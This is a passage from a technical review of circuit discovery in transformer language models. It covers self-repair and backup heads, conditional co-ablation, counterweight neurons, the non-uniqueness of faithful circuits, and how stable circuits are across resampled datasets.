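Adding the denoising search made the circuits more complete by the removal measure. When Chen's team removed EAP's 1,000-edge IOI circuit, the model's accuracy fell to 39% if the search had used only noising, 29% if it had used only denoising, and 26% if it had used both. The circuits from denoising alone were less faithful, but the combined circuits were about as faithful as those from noising, or more so in EAP's case. Edge Pruning's results also depended less on the random seed, because it no longer had to pick one edge of each OR gate arbitrarily.

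The proportions of AND, OR and ADDER edges varied with the search method. In 1,000-edge IOI circuits, Edge Pruning found 605 ADDER edges and about 200 of each other type. EAP found 246 OR edges, the fewest of its three types. ACDC's counts were closer together, between 259 and 429. Edge Pruning and EAP favour edges with large individual effects, so they are less likely to select AND and OR edges, which share the effect of one gate.

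If the noising and denoising circuits have the same number of edges, the AND and OR counts must be equal, because each circuit consists of the shared edges plus the edges unique to it. The proportions are therefore weak evidence of how common each gate is in the model. A cut-off can also mislabel an edge. For example, an ADDER edge that narrowly misses selection in the denoising search is labelled AND. Other arrangements, such as a component that responds when exactly one of its inputs is active, have no label of their own.

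### Self-repair and the Hydra effect

OR gates are one way a model can keep working after it loses a component. The backup name mover heads in the IOI circuit are an example of self-repair, in which later components change in ways that partly compensate for an ablated one.

A model can compensate almost completely for removed heads. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three name movers from GPT-2 small, and the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

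McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a larger model, a version of Chinchilla with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a named athlete plays, and compared two measures of each layer's importance:

- The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer.
- The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer's output comes from another prompt and all later layers respond to the change.

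For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than its direct effect. It should usually be at least as large, because the ablation also takes information away from later layers.

McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer at a time and measured how the direct effects of later layers changed. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less when the attention layer supporting that answer was ablated.

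In the middle layers, where these effects were strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between the layer's direct effect and the later compensation explained 92% of the variance. Almost all of that compensation came from MLP blocks suppressing the logit less, and little came from other attention heads.

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads resulted from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training might sometimes break components by accident and so favour models that can cope, but they call this conjecture.

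### How repair distorts ablation scores

Self-repair makes a component look less important than it is. Suppose a model's logit difference is the sum of the contributions of three heads, P, H and B. P contributes 3 and H contributes 1.5. B contributes nothing while P is working, but 2 if P is missing.

| Head ablated | Logit difference | Apparent importance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | – |
| P | 3.5 | 1 |
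| H | 3 | 1.5 |
| B | 4.5 | 0 |

P contributes twice as much as H, yet ablation ranks it lower. B looks useless.

A greedy search can then return a circuit that misrepresents how the intact model works. If the search cuts any head whose removal lowers the score by less than 1.2, and it tests P first, it cuts P. B now contributes 2, so the search keeps it, along with H. The resulting circuit scores 3.5 out of 4.5, but it includes B, which was inactive in the intact model, and omits P, which contributed the most.

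Repair in Chinchilla was usually incomplete, so automated ablation still provides some signal, as McGrath and colleagues point out. A gradient from the clean run can't detect a fully dormant backup, because its gradient is zero.

### Searching for backups after removing the main heads

Gong and colleagues prove that an idle backup can be impossible to identify from the intact model. They construct a backup and a useless component with the same activation, the same gradient and the same lack of effect when ablated. Any score based only on those measurements must be the same for both.

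Their method, conditional co-ablation (CoAx), therefore compares two states of the model:

1. Choose a primary set S of components whose backups are of interest, such as the three name movers.
2. Ablate each other head u in the intact model and record how the logits change.
3. Ablate S and take the resulting logits as a new baseline.
4. With S still missing, ablate each head u again and record the further change.
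5. Rank the heads by how much their effect has grown.

Written out, the score is

score(u) = E(z_S − z_{S+u}) − E(z − z_u)

where z holds the intact model's logits and the subscripts list what is missing. E measures the size of a change in the logits. It is the variance of the changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model, averaged over prompts. The method doesn't need to know the right answer. For the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1 8B, it took six minutes on one graphics processor with 48 prompts.

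On IOI, Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads outside the primary set and checked how high the eight known backups ranked. Their measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. CoAx scored 0.941, against 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. Ranking heads by their effect after the removal, without subtracting their earlier effect, scored 0.758.

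The result depended on which heads were removed. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage caused by removing them. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave an average AUC of 0.40, slightly worse than chance.

Next, they tested whether adding the top eight heads would make an incomplete version of the IOI circuit more complete. They removed the name movers from both the circuit and the full model and measured incompleteness as the gap between the two drops in logit difference. For example, if the drop were 0.30 in the model and 0.77 in the circuit, the incompleteness would be 0.47.

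| Circuit | Incompleteness |
|---|---|
| Starting circuit | 0.47 |
| With eight random heads | 0.50 |
| Published circuit, with its known backups | 0.30 |
| With CoAx's top eight heads | 0.24 |
| With the eight heads that had the largest effect after the removal | 0.18 |

CoAx's heads halved the gap and did better than the published backups. But this tests only one K, the three name movers, whereas Wang and colleagues' definition covers every K. The last row also shows that a circuit can match this one response without containing the right heads. When Gong's team ablated those eight heads together with the name movers, the logit difference differed by 1.71 from its value when they ablated the known backups. The distance was 0.99 for CoAx's heads, though it was only somewhat larger, 1.24, for random heads.

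Evidence from other behaviours is weaker. In 11 of 12 further tests on other groups of heads and types of prompt, CoAx's scores had a positive rank correlation with a separate measure of repair, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, circuits for repeating earlier text became more complete with CoAx's heads than with random ones, but in three of them, adding the next-strongest induction heads worked at least as well. Someone must also supply the primary set, so CoAx can complete a known circuit but cannot find one from scratch.

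### Opposition that was there all along

A component can appear to repair damage without taking over the ablated component's work. The late MLP blocks that McGrath and colleagues studied were already lowering the top answer's score before the ablation, and afterwards they lowered it less. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of what researchers call self-repair happens this way. They call a component that opposes another in this way a counterweight.

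The next example reuses P, which contributes 3, and leaves out H. In one model, P has a dormant backup, and in the other, it has a counterweight that subtracts two-thirds of whatever P contributes.

| | Dormant backup | Counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| Its contribution while P works | 0 | −2 |
| Its contribution after P is gone | +2 | 0 |
| Model's output, before and after | 3, then 2 | 1, then 0 |
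| Drop from removing P | 1 | 1 |

In both models, removing P lowers the output by 1 instead of 3, and the other component's contribution rises by 2. An experimenter who looked only at these changes could not distinguish the models.

Ahmad and colleagues try to separate them by weakening P's signal gradually. They take a pair of prompts with opposite answers and find the component's activation on each. With m as the midpoint of the two and Δ as the partner's value minus the clean one, they set the activation to

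a(λ) = m − λΔ/2

The number λ is the dose. A dose of +1 leaves the clean value in place, 0 removes whatever distinguishes the two prompts, and −1 swaps in the partner's value. Suppose the clean value is 6 and the partner's is 2. A dose of 0 then sets the activation to the midpoint, 4, and a dose of ½ sets it to 5. Zero ablation sets it to 0, which is a dose of −2, well past the partner's value. Mean ablation is near a dose of 0 on average, but it can be far off for individual pairs. For one of the IOI name movers, it fell outside the range from −1 to +1 on 40% of pairs.

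The main experiments asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried a little over half of the total effect on the answer. Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose on those neurons and measured the contributions of 81 later directions, which were mostly neurons or single channels of attention heads. A direction's contribution is how much support for the right answer disappears when its activation comes from the partner prompt, under the same dose. They fitted a straight line to each:

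contribution = own + γλ

"Own" is the contribution at a dose of 0, and γ is the slope, or how strongly the direction responds to the core neurons. A direction with a negative γ is a counterweight, and one with a positive γ is a relay, which passes the signal on. Of the 81 directions, 52 were counterweights, 16 were relays and 13 had no reliable slope. The directions were selected for their links to words for truth or falsehood, so the ratio may not hold for other components.

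On true statements, one Gemma neuron's fitted contribution to the right answer was −1.06 with the signal intact (dose +1), −0.33 with it removed (dose 0) and +0.40 with it reversed (dose −1). Removing the signal eliminated most of the neuron's opposition to the right answer, but the neuron supported that answer only once the signal was reversed. An ablation that overshoots, reversing the signal instead of just removing it, could therefore make such a neuron look like a backup.

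In GPT-2 small, Ahmad and colleagues intervened at varying strengths on two of the three IOI name movers. Of the ten later heads that this could affect, seven responded linearly, all with negative slopes. Five of those heads are on their list of backup name movers. The steepest slope, −0.89, belonged to a negative name mover, and the next steepest was −0.13. They conclude that the reported backup is the release of a coupling that was already active.

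### What would separate the two readings

A negative slope does not distinguish a counterweight from a backup, because a backup that contributes more as the main signal fades also has one. The two differ most clearly in the intact model, where a counterweight reduces support for the right answer and a dormant backup has no effect. Gong and colleagues found that the IOI backups as a group already contributed 0.57 in favour of the right answer before any removal. That fits components whose support grows after a loss better than it fits components whose opposition shrinks. The comparison is rough, because Gong and colleagues counted only direct contributions to the output, while Ahmad's team also counted effects through later components.

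CoAx scores can also help distinguish backups from counterweights. In the invented example, ablating the backup has an effect of 0 while P works and 2 once P is removed, whereas the counterweight's effect shrinks from 2 to 0. CoAx ranks heads by how much their effect grows, so it would put the backup first and the counterweight last. The known IOI backups ranked near the top. An overshooting ablation could make the two harder to tell apart, since a counterweight that has switched to supporting the answer may also have a larger effect than before.

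Another test by Gong and colleagues cannot distinguish between the readings. After removing the name movers, they held CoAx's top eight heads at the outputs they had before the removal, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.90. In the example, freezing the backup at 0 lowers the logit difference by 2, and so does freezing the counterweight at −2, because it keeps subtracting.

Ahmad and colleagues rely mainly on the shape of the response. If a component switches on, its response should stay flat until the signal falls below some level and then rise, while a fixed coupling should give a straight line. Straight lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at +½ and −½ with a typical error of 9% of each direction's range. But those doses lie between the fitted ones, so any smooth curve should do well. Joining neighbouring measurements with straight segments reduced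 the squared error, scaled by measurement noise, to about a quarter of its value for the straight lines, and a quadratic reduced it to about a sixth. They accept that the test shows the response is smooth but does not show that it is linear.

Averaging over prompts could also hide an abrupt change, because if a head switched on at a different dose for each prompt, its average contribution would still rise gradually. Measuring each prompt separately at closely spaced doses would test this, especially for heads that contribute almost nothing in the intact model.

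The evidence from the weights has a similar limit. Directions whose input weights lined up more closely with the core neuron's output tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. This suggests the connection exists before any ablation, but a backup also needs some connection to the component it replaces, or it could not respond when that component is removed.

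The two readings require different searches. A counterweight affects the output of the intact model, so noising can find it, and a circuit that leaves it out will score higher than the model, as the IOI circuit does without its negative name movers. A dormant backup doesn't affect the output until another component fails, so finding it requires a further round of ablations for every set of components that might be removed.

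## Whether several different circuits can be equally faithful

Backup components give a model more than one way to reach the same answer, so several of its circuits might pass the same tests on the same task. A search would then return just one of them, though researchers usually write as if only one existed, as in "the IOI circuit".

### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit. They borrowed the term "identifiable" from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data allow only one set of values for its parameters. They call an explanation identifiable if no conflicting explanation meets the same standards.

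Their main example is an MLP with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Several algorithms can compute even this function. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

The researchers searched for explanations in two directions. Starting from circuits, they ran every subnetwork by itself and kept those that computed XOR perfectly. They then listed the logic gates that each neuron in these circuits could be computing. Suppose a neuron outputs how many of its two inputs are 1. If outputs above 0.5 count as 1, the neuron computes OR, and if the cut-off is 1.5, it computes AND. The researchers counted an interpretation of the whole circuit only if the gates of later neurons were consistent with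 those of earlier ones.

They started with two algorithms that compute XOR and looked for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate results. To test a group of neurons, they replaced its activations with those from another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They counted only groups that passed every time.

Neither direction led to a single explanation:

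| Question | Answer for one XOR network |
|---|---|
| Which subnetwork computes XOR? | 85 subnetworks do so perfectly |
| Which gates does a given subnetwork use? | 536 consistent interpretations on average |
| Which algorithm does the network follow? | Both of the tested algorithms fit perfectly |
| Which neurons carry out the algorithm? | 159 perfect matches for the two algorithms together |

Some of these explanations may differ only trivially. Adding a useless edge to a perfect circuit produces another perfect circuit, so the 85 circuits may not be 85 distinct mechanisms. XOR also has only four input combinations, so a circuit can easily get all of them right. But useless edges do not explain why two different algorithms both fit perfectly, and Méloux and colleagues report that preferring simpler or sparser explanations still left more than one.

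The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. The researchers trained networks on various logic gates and widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. The circuit search's counts are too low, because it tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network's components. No network had exactly one explanation in the first search, and fewer than 2% did in the second.

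Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, although the trend was no longer significant beyond four gates. Language models learn a huge number of tasks, which might limit the alternatives for each one, but they are also far larger than these networks. Méloux and colleagues found the same problem in a somewhat larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers, with only three neurons each, contained 3,209 valid circuits. Joining any of these to the unchanged earlier layers gives a valid circuit for the whole network.

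### A counting argument for language models

A language model has too many circuits to enumerate. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* instead tries to prove that a model can have several faithful circuits with few edges in common. The argument has three premises:

1. **Contributions add up.** On a given prompt, each edge adds a fixed amount to the logits, whichever other edges the circuit keeps. A circuit's output is then a baseline plus the sum of its edges' contributions, with a small error.
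2. **Circuits outnumber distinguishable sums.** If there are more circuits of a given size than there are noticeably different sums, at least two circuits must have nearly the same sum.
3. **The model's top answer has a clear lead.** If the top answer leads by 3 on every prompt, each logit can move by anything less than 1.5 without changing the answer.

A model with 40 edges has about 138 billion circuits that keep exactly 20 of them. If we sort these circuits into 1,000 bins by the sum of their edges' contributions, circuits in the same bin will have almost the same output. At least one bin must contain about 138 million circuits or more.

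Two circuits in the same bin may still be almost identical. If they share 19 of their 20 edges, their Jaccard index is 19/21, or 0.90. The paper therefore requires some bin to contain more circuits than could all overlap heavily with any one of them. In the 40-edge example, about 25 million circuits share at least 16 edges with a given circuit, so a bin of 138 million must contain two that share no more than 15 of their 20 edges. Their Jaccard index could still be as high as 0.6. The count can't guarantee a smaller overlap, because 265 million circuits share at least 15 edges with a given circuit. To guarantee a pair that shares no more than half of its edges, a bin would need about 52 billion circuits, so the condition would allow only two bins.

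The argument also becomes weaker as the number of prompts grows, because the two circuits have to match on all of them. With 1,000 distinguishable outputs per prompt, two prompts give a million bins and four give a trillion, which is more than the 138 billion circuits, so possibly no two circuits share a bin. The paper describes the number of bins as growing only polynomially, but its formula has the number of prompts in the exponent. The proof uses one edge for each head and MLP block, or 156 for GPT-2 small. That gives at most about 10⁴⁷ circuits, fewer than the 10⁴⁸ bins from sixteen prompts with 1,000 outputs each. Prompts for the same task probably produce similar contributions, so matches may still be common, but the counting argument does not prove that they are.

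Two circuits can also match without either being faithful, because both could be wrong in the same way. For example, every circuit in the crowded bin might answer "John" when the full model answers "Mary". The proof separately assumes that the two circuits' logits are close to the full model's.

The additivity premise is doubtful too. At an OR gate, for example, one input's contribution depends on whether the other is present. Additivity may also hold approximately near the intact model but fail for a circuit that removes 96% of the edges. The proof therefore shows how faithful circuits with little overlap could arise, but the evidence that GPT-2 has them comes from experiments.

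### Circuits with almost no edges in common

The experiments in "All Circuits Lead to Rome" mostly used GPT-2 small and a method that learns a mask over the edges. Unlike Edge Pruning, this method sets the removed edges to zero, so that the circuit has to work without help from corrupted activations. It minimises a sum of four penalties:

loss = task errors + λ₁ × circuit size + λ₂ × performance without the circuit + λ₃ × overlap with earlier circuits

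The last term is new. After finding one circuit, the researchers search again and penalise the edges they have already used.

For IOI, this produced two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt, but they shared only 96 edges. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. The table below gives results for three of the tasks. The accuracies are for the circuits found with the overlap penalty, and the last column is for circuits found by changing only the random seed.

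| Task | Accuracy of the two circuits | Jaccard index with penalty | Jaccard index without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 100%, 100% | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 97%, 93% | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| Docstring | 99%, 100% | 0.11 | 0.21 |

The circuits differed much less in their components than in their edges. The two IOI circuits each used around 70% of the model's heads and other nodes, and the Jaccard index between their sets of nodes was 0.64.

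"All Circuits Lead to Rome" describes such circuits as alternative mechanisms that are all active in the intact model. But the two IOI circuits are not independent backups for each other. Removing the first leaves 1,193 of the second's 1,289 edges in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%, about chance. The second circuit may depend on the 96 edges it shares with the first, or the remaining edges outside both circuits may interfere with it. The search also favours circuits whose removal breaks the task.

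Accuracy is also a lenient test of faithfulness. Suppose ten edges each add 1 to the logit difference, and a circuit passes if it reaches 3. Any three edges are then enough, which gives 120 minimal circuits, many pairs of which share no edges. But the intact model uses all ten edges, and each of these circuits leaves out seven of them. If a circuit had to match the full model's logit difference of 10, only the circuit with all ten edges would pass.

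Results from Edge Pruning suggest that something similar happens in GPT-2. When the researchers trained its masks only to get the IOI answers right, the two least similar circuits from different random seeds had a Jaccard index of 0.06. When they trained the masks to match the full model's output distribution, the lowest index rose to 0.34, and the average circuit grew from 320 edges to 499. The stricter objective therefore removed much of the variation between circuits, but not all of it.

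### A circuit with three edges

The same researchers searched for 20 IOI circuits with the overlap penalty and found that only 11 edges appeared in all of them. They present this as evidence against a common core. But those 11 edges alone reached over 90% accuracy, so the circuits share a small set of edges that can do most of the task.

Searching within the 11 edges produced a smaller circuit of three edges, with an accuracy of 86.7%. The edges form a chain from the input to the first MLP block, then to the value input of head 7 in layer 10, and then to the output.

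That head is one of the two negative name movers in the circuit Wang and colleagues found, so in the intact model it lowers the right answer's score. The chain leaves out the query and key inputs that direct the head's attention, so the head should attend equally to every token. It would then lower John's score more than Mary's, because John occurs twice. If this is the explanation, the three-edge circuit gets the right answer by a method the intact model does not use.

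The researchers also removed the three edges from the full model. Removing any one of them left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, so the model doesn't need any single one of the three. Removing any two reduced accuracy to about 31%. Surprisingly, with the edge from the head to the output already gone, cutting the head's value input as well lowered accuracy from 99.8% to 31.6%. At that point the head could affect the answer only through the few components that come after it.

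This result concerns the full model, but in the three-edge circuit, cutting any edge disconnects the input from the output. The three edges were also hard to replace as a group. When the researchers excluded them from the search, they could not find an accurate circuit for the whole IOI task. They found accurate circuits only by searching separately for prompts with each order of the two names.

### Different circuits that do the same job

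Two circuits can have different edges and still carry out the same computation. Makou and colleagues tested this with their copying task. The model reads five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again. It must then produce the target word. The task is the same whether the words are common or rare.

The researchers divided words into four bands by their frequency in Pythia's training text and added a control condition that mixed the bands. For each of five models, they ran ACDC on three samples of prompts from each condition, which gave 75 circuits. Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, which could suggest that the models have special circuitry for rare words.

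To check, they took the core of edges that appeared in all five conditions and added the edges that appeared in only one condition. If these extra edges were specialised for one band, they should help mainly on that band. The table shows how much the extra edges raised accuracy, in percentage points.

| Pythia model | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands | Gain on own band | Gain on other bands |
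|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| 160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| 410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| 1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 75.6 | 73.3 |

The edges that seemed specific to one band helped almost as much on the others. Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization, because the circuits look specialized but show no reliable sign of computing different things. The edges' small advantage on their original band was statistically significant with resampling but not with mean ablation, and it nearly vanished with zero ablation.

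Circuits from different samples of the same band were also interchangeable. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits from a band. Yet each circuit did about as well on the other samples' test prompts as on its own.

The edges common to all five conditions recovered 71% of the full circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Adding edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. This suggests that ACDC often finds most of the same computation but leaves out different parts of it each time.

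Makou's team also took the residual stream at the last position of one prompt and put it into a prompt from a different band. In models above 70 million parameters, the output switched to the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time. The success rates for swaps between bands and swaps within a band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. This is stronger evidence for a common mechanism than circuit accuracy alone, because it tests the model's own activations. But the test covers only the last position, where the models may already have retrieved the answer.

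In the largest model, however, the circuits for common words could not fully substitute for those for rare words. Circuits from the two more common bands scored only 72% on rarer words, while circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on common words. Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, because the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the edges in the others.

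### Could these tests detect a real difference?

To check that their test would not find every pair of circuits interchangeable, Makou's team trained ten tiny transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, ablating attention heads in the last three layers damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and ablating the MLP blocks in those layers did the reverse. The researchers therefore knew before searching for circuits that the two rules relied on different components in those six models.

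They then applied the same search and tests to the six models:

| | Circuits for the same rule | Circuits for different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Accuracy when swapped | nearly unchanged | 58% |

Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, so the tests can detect two mechanisms in different parts of a model. The result does not show that they would detect two mechanisms that shared most of their components.

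The copying result has other limits. The smallest advantage on the original band that the tests could reliably detect was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. Each circuit keeps or removes an edge at every token position at once, so the researchers could not see whether the model handled rare words differently at particular positions. They also could not see differences between features inside a component. Finally, they had to test only the selected edges, because keeping a component's other outgoing edges hides differences between circuits.

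Makou and colleagues repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement and again found that edges transferred well between bands. On average, a core of edges from at least three conditions matched the full circuits' accuracy in all five models. Other differences matter, though. Rai and colleagues found that circuits for one variant of a task were faithful to another variant in fewer than half of the pairs they tested.

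Makou's team distinguishes three reasons why circuits may vary: the search is noisy, one computation can have several minimal circuits, or the model has redundant mechanisms. They argue that showing redundancy would require ablating several circuits. If the circuits were redundant, the behaviour should survive the loss of any one of them, but in the copying experiment each removal reduced accuracy to almost zero. This result is better explained by a single mechanism, from which a search can select different parts, than by several independent mechanisms.

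### Reporting the shared core

One response is to accept that a search will return one circuit among many. Makou and colleagues recommend running the search several times and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. This separates the stable parts of the circuit from accidental choices, but it multiplies the computation. Their experiments on the copying task took about 736 hours of GPU time for models of at most 1.4 billion parameters.

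The core can also leave out something essential. Suppose three routes can each carry a signal, and each search keeps one at random. Each route appears in about a third of the runs, so a majority vote discards all three and the resulting circuit fails. A core therefore needs its own faithfulness test, and it may not show the alternatives that caused the disagreement.

A stable core may not be specific to the task either. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. Circuits made of whole components were consistent across examples of a task, but ablating one task's circuit damaged performance on an unrelated task about as much as ablating the unrelated task's own circuit did. The circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLP blocks. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but varied too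 much between examples to describe the task as a whole. The components that recur across a task's circuits may therefore be ones the model needs for almost every task.

### Adding stricter criteria

A second response is to add requirements until fewer circuits pass. One is to match the full output distribution, as in the Edge Pruning experiment. Méloux and colleagues suggest drawing on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model accurately describes a more detailed one. An explanation would then have to account for all of the network's states and justify leaving out any component. They also discuss testing an explanation against several criteria instead of optimising one.

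Stricter criteria require more computation and make simple circuits harder to find. A circuit that must match every output will usually be larger than one that only has to choose the right name, and in a large model perhaps no small circuit will pass. Some criteria would also make the choice between circuits arbitrary. If two circuits carry out different algorithms and one has a single extra node, the size difference is a poor reason to believe that the model uses the smaller one.

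Requiring a stable result has a similar weakness. *Certified Circuits* (2026) introduces a way to certify that a circuit will not change if the dataset changes by a limited amount. This guards against circuits that depend on accidental features of the examples, but it does not rule out other circuits that are just as faithful. A search could return the same circuit every time because it always breaks ties the same way.

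### Asking only for prediction and control

Méloux and colleagues also consider dropping the demand for a unique explanation and asking only that an explanation help people predict or control the model's behaviour. They compare this with classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, so a physicist can use whichever is more convenient.

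This means giving up the claim to have found how the model works. It also limits what someone can infer about new situations, because two circuits that agree on every tested prompt may disagree on others. If neither is known to be the model's own mechanism, there is little basis for choosing between their predictions. The two formulations in physics are mathematically equivalent wherever both apply, whereas circuits have usually agreed only on a sample of prompts.

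Whether other circuits matter for controlling a model also depends on the goal. Changing an answer once requires finding only one set of components that does so, even if others would work too, like the non-overlapping sets of neurons that Yavuz found. But to ensure that a model can no longer produce a harmful answer, someone has to know that no other circuit can still produce it.

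## Whether the same circuit comes back when the data or the settings change

If several circuits can pass the same tests, the one a search returns may depend on the prompts and search settings the researcher chose. Someone who repeats the study with different but equally reasonable choices could then report a different circuit for the same behaviour.

### A circuit as a statistical estimate

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, by Méloux and colleagues, treats circuit discovery as a problem in statistics. A researcher wants to know an edge's average effect over every prompt that fits the task, but can measure it only on a sample, the prompts in a dataset. Searches such as EAP average each edge's estimated effects over those prompts, rank the edges by this average and keep those above a cut-off.

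The averages may change only slightly from one sample of prompts to the next, but a slight change can move an edge across the cut-off, which adds it to the circuit or removes it. Suppose two edges have true scores of 0.0100 and 0.0099, and the circuit has room for only one of them. Each estimate has a standard error (its typical distance from the true score) of 0.001. The difference between the two estimates then has a standard error of √2 × 0.001 = 0.0014, which is 14 times the true difference. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the weaker edge gets the higher estimate in 47% of samples. Ranking the two edges correctly 95% of the time would take about 540 times as many prompts.

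A large graph can have many edges near the cut-off. Suppose a circuit has room for 100 edges, 60 edges score far above the cut-off, and another 80 are almost tied for the remaining 40 places. Circuits found from two samples of the data will share the 60 high-scoring edges and, on average, 20 of the others. Their Jaccard index is then 80/120 = 0.67, even though the edges' scores barely differ between the samples.

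Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability from the lack of a unique circuit. With unlimited prompts, the search would be stable because it would always choose the edge that scores 0.0100, but a circuit with the other edge might be just as faithful. Instability can be a sign that several circuits fit, but it can also come from small samples or inaccurate scores, which researchers can improve.

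### How far the scores and circuits vary

To see how much of the variation comes from the model itself, Méloux and colleagues used exact patching to measure the effects of edges in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was typically about half the mean. With EAP's gradient estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. The estimates had smaller standard deviations than the exact effects, but their means were smaller by a larger factor.

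Averaging over prompts reduces this noise. With 100 prompts, the standard error is 5% of the mean score if the standard deviation is half the mean, and 10% if the standard deviation equals the mean, as in the two-edge example. In the second case, matching the exact method's precision takes four times as many prompts. With enough prompts, even a noisy estimate can reliably identify the strongest edges.

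Méloux's team then tested how much whole circuits changed when the data changed. They used EAP-IG to find circuits for IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and a version of that Llama model trained to follow instructions. They made 100 datasets by bootstrap resampling, which means drawing prompts at random from the original dataset and putting each one back before the next draw, so some prompts appear more than once and others not at all. They ran the whole search on each dataset and compared the resulting circuits.

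The mean Jaccard index was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their edges. The table below breaks down the average. "Error" is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

| Task | Model | Mean Jaccard index | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 11% |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 66% |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 69% |
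| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 21% |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 21% |
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 8% |
| Subject-verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 80% |
| Subject-verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 75% |

GPT-2's perfect score on subject-verb agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the usual search kept only one edge for that task in a separate comparison of settings. Without that row, the average Jaccard index is 0.50.

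Méloux and colleagues conclude that reliable circuits are harder to find in larger models. The IOI results fit this, since the Jaccard index falls from 0.67 in GPT-2 to below 0.4 in the Llama models. But the Llama circuits for IOI were poor, giving a different answer from the full model on about two-thirds of prompts. They were probably also tiny, because the IOI circuits in the comparison of settings had only seven edges in each Llama model. If two seven-edge circuits differ in two edges each, their index is only 5/9, or 0.56. The Greater-Than results are better evidence that instability isn't limited to failed circuits, because those circuits matched the model on 79% of prompts and still overlapped little.

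An average can also hide large differences between pairs of circuits. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, the Jaccard index had a mean of 0.39 and a standard deviation of 0.33, so some pairs must have been nearly identical while others shared almost nothing.

Circuits overlapped more when the researchers generated new datasets instead of resampling an existing one, with a mean Jaccard index of 0.79. New prompts should normally cause at least as much variation as resampling old ones, so the datasets in the two experiments probably differed in some other way, such as their size. The circuits' errors also suggest this. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, the error was 15% with the new datasets and 66% with the resampled ones. The figure of 0.561 may therefore depend heavily on the particular datasets used.

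Méloux's team recommends that researchers report the average overlap from at least 100 bootstrap resamples along with any circuit. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. In the bootstrap experiment, only GPT-2's circuit for subject-verb agreement reached it.

### Better scores and other searches

More accurate scores should remove some of this variation. Wu and colleagues tested this with CEAP, their correction to how EAP-IG averages gradients. For each task, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000, searched for a circuit on each set, and compared all six pairs of circuits. They repeated this for several circuit sizes in four models.

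The reduction in variance is substantial, according to the paper's abstract, but in some comparisons CEAP's circuits were only about as stable as EAP-IG's. No scoring method can remove all the variation, because exact effects also differ from prompt to prompt.

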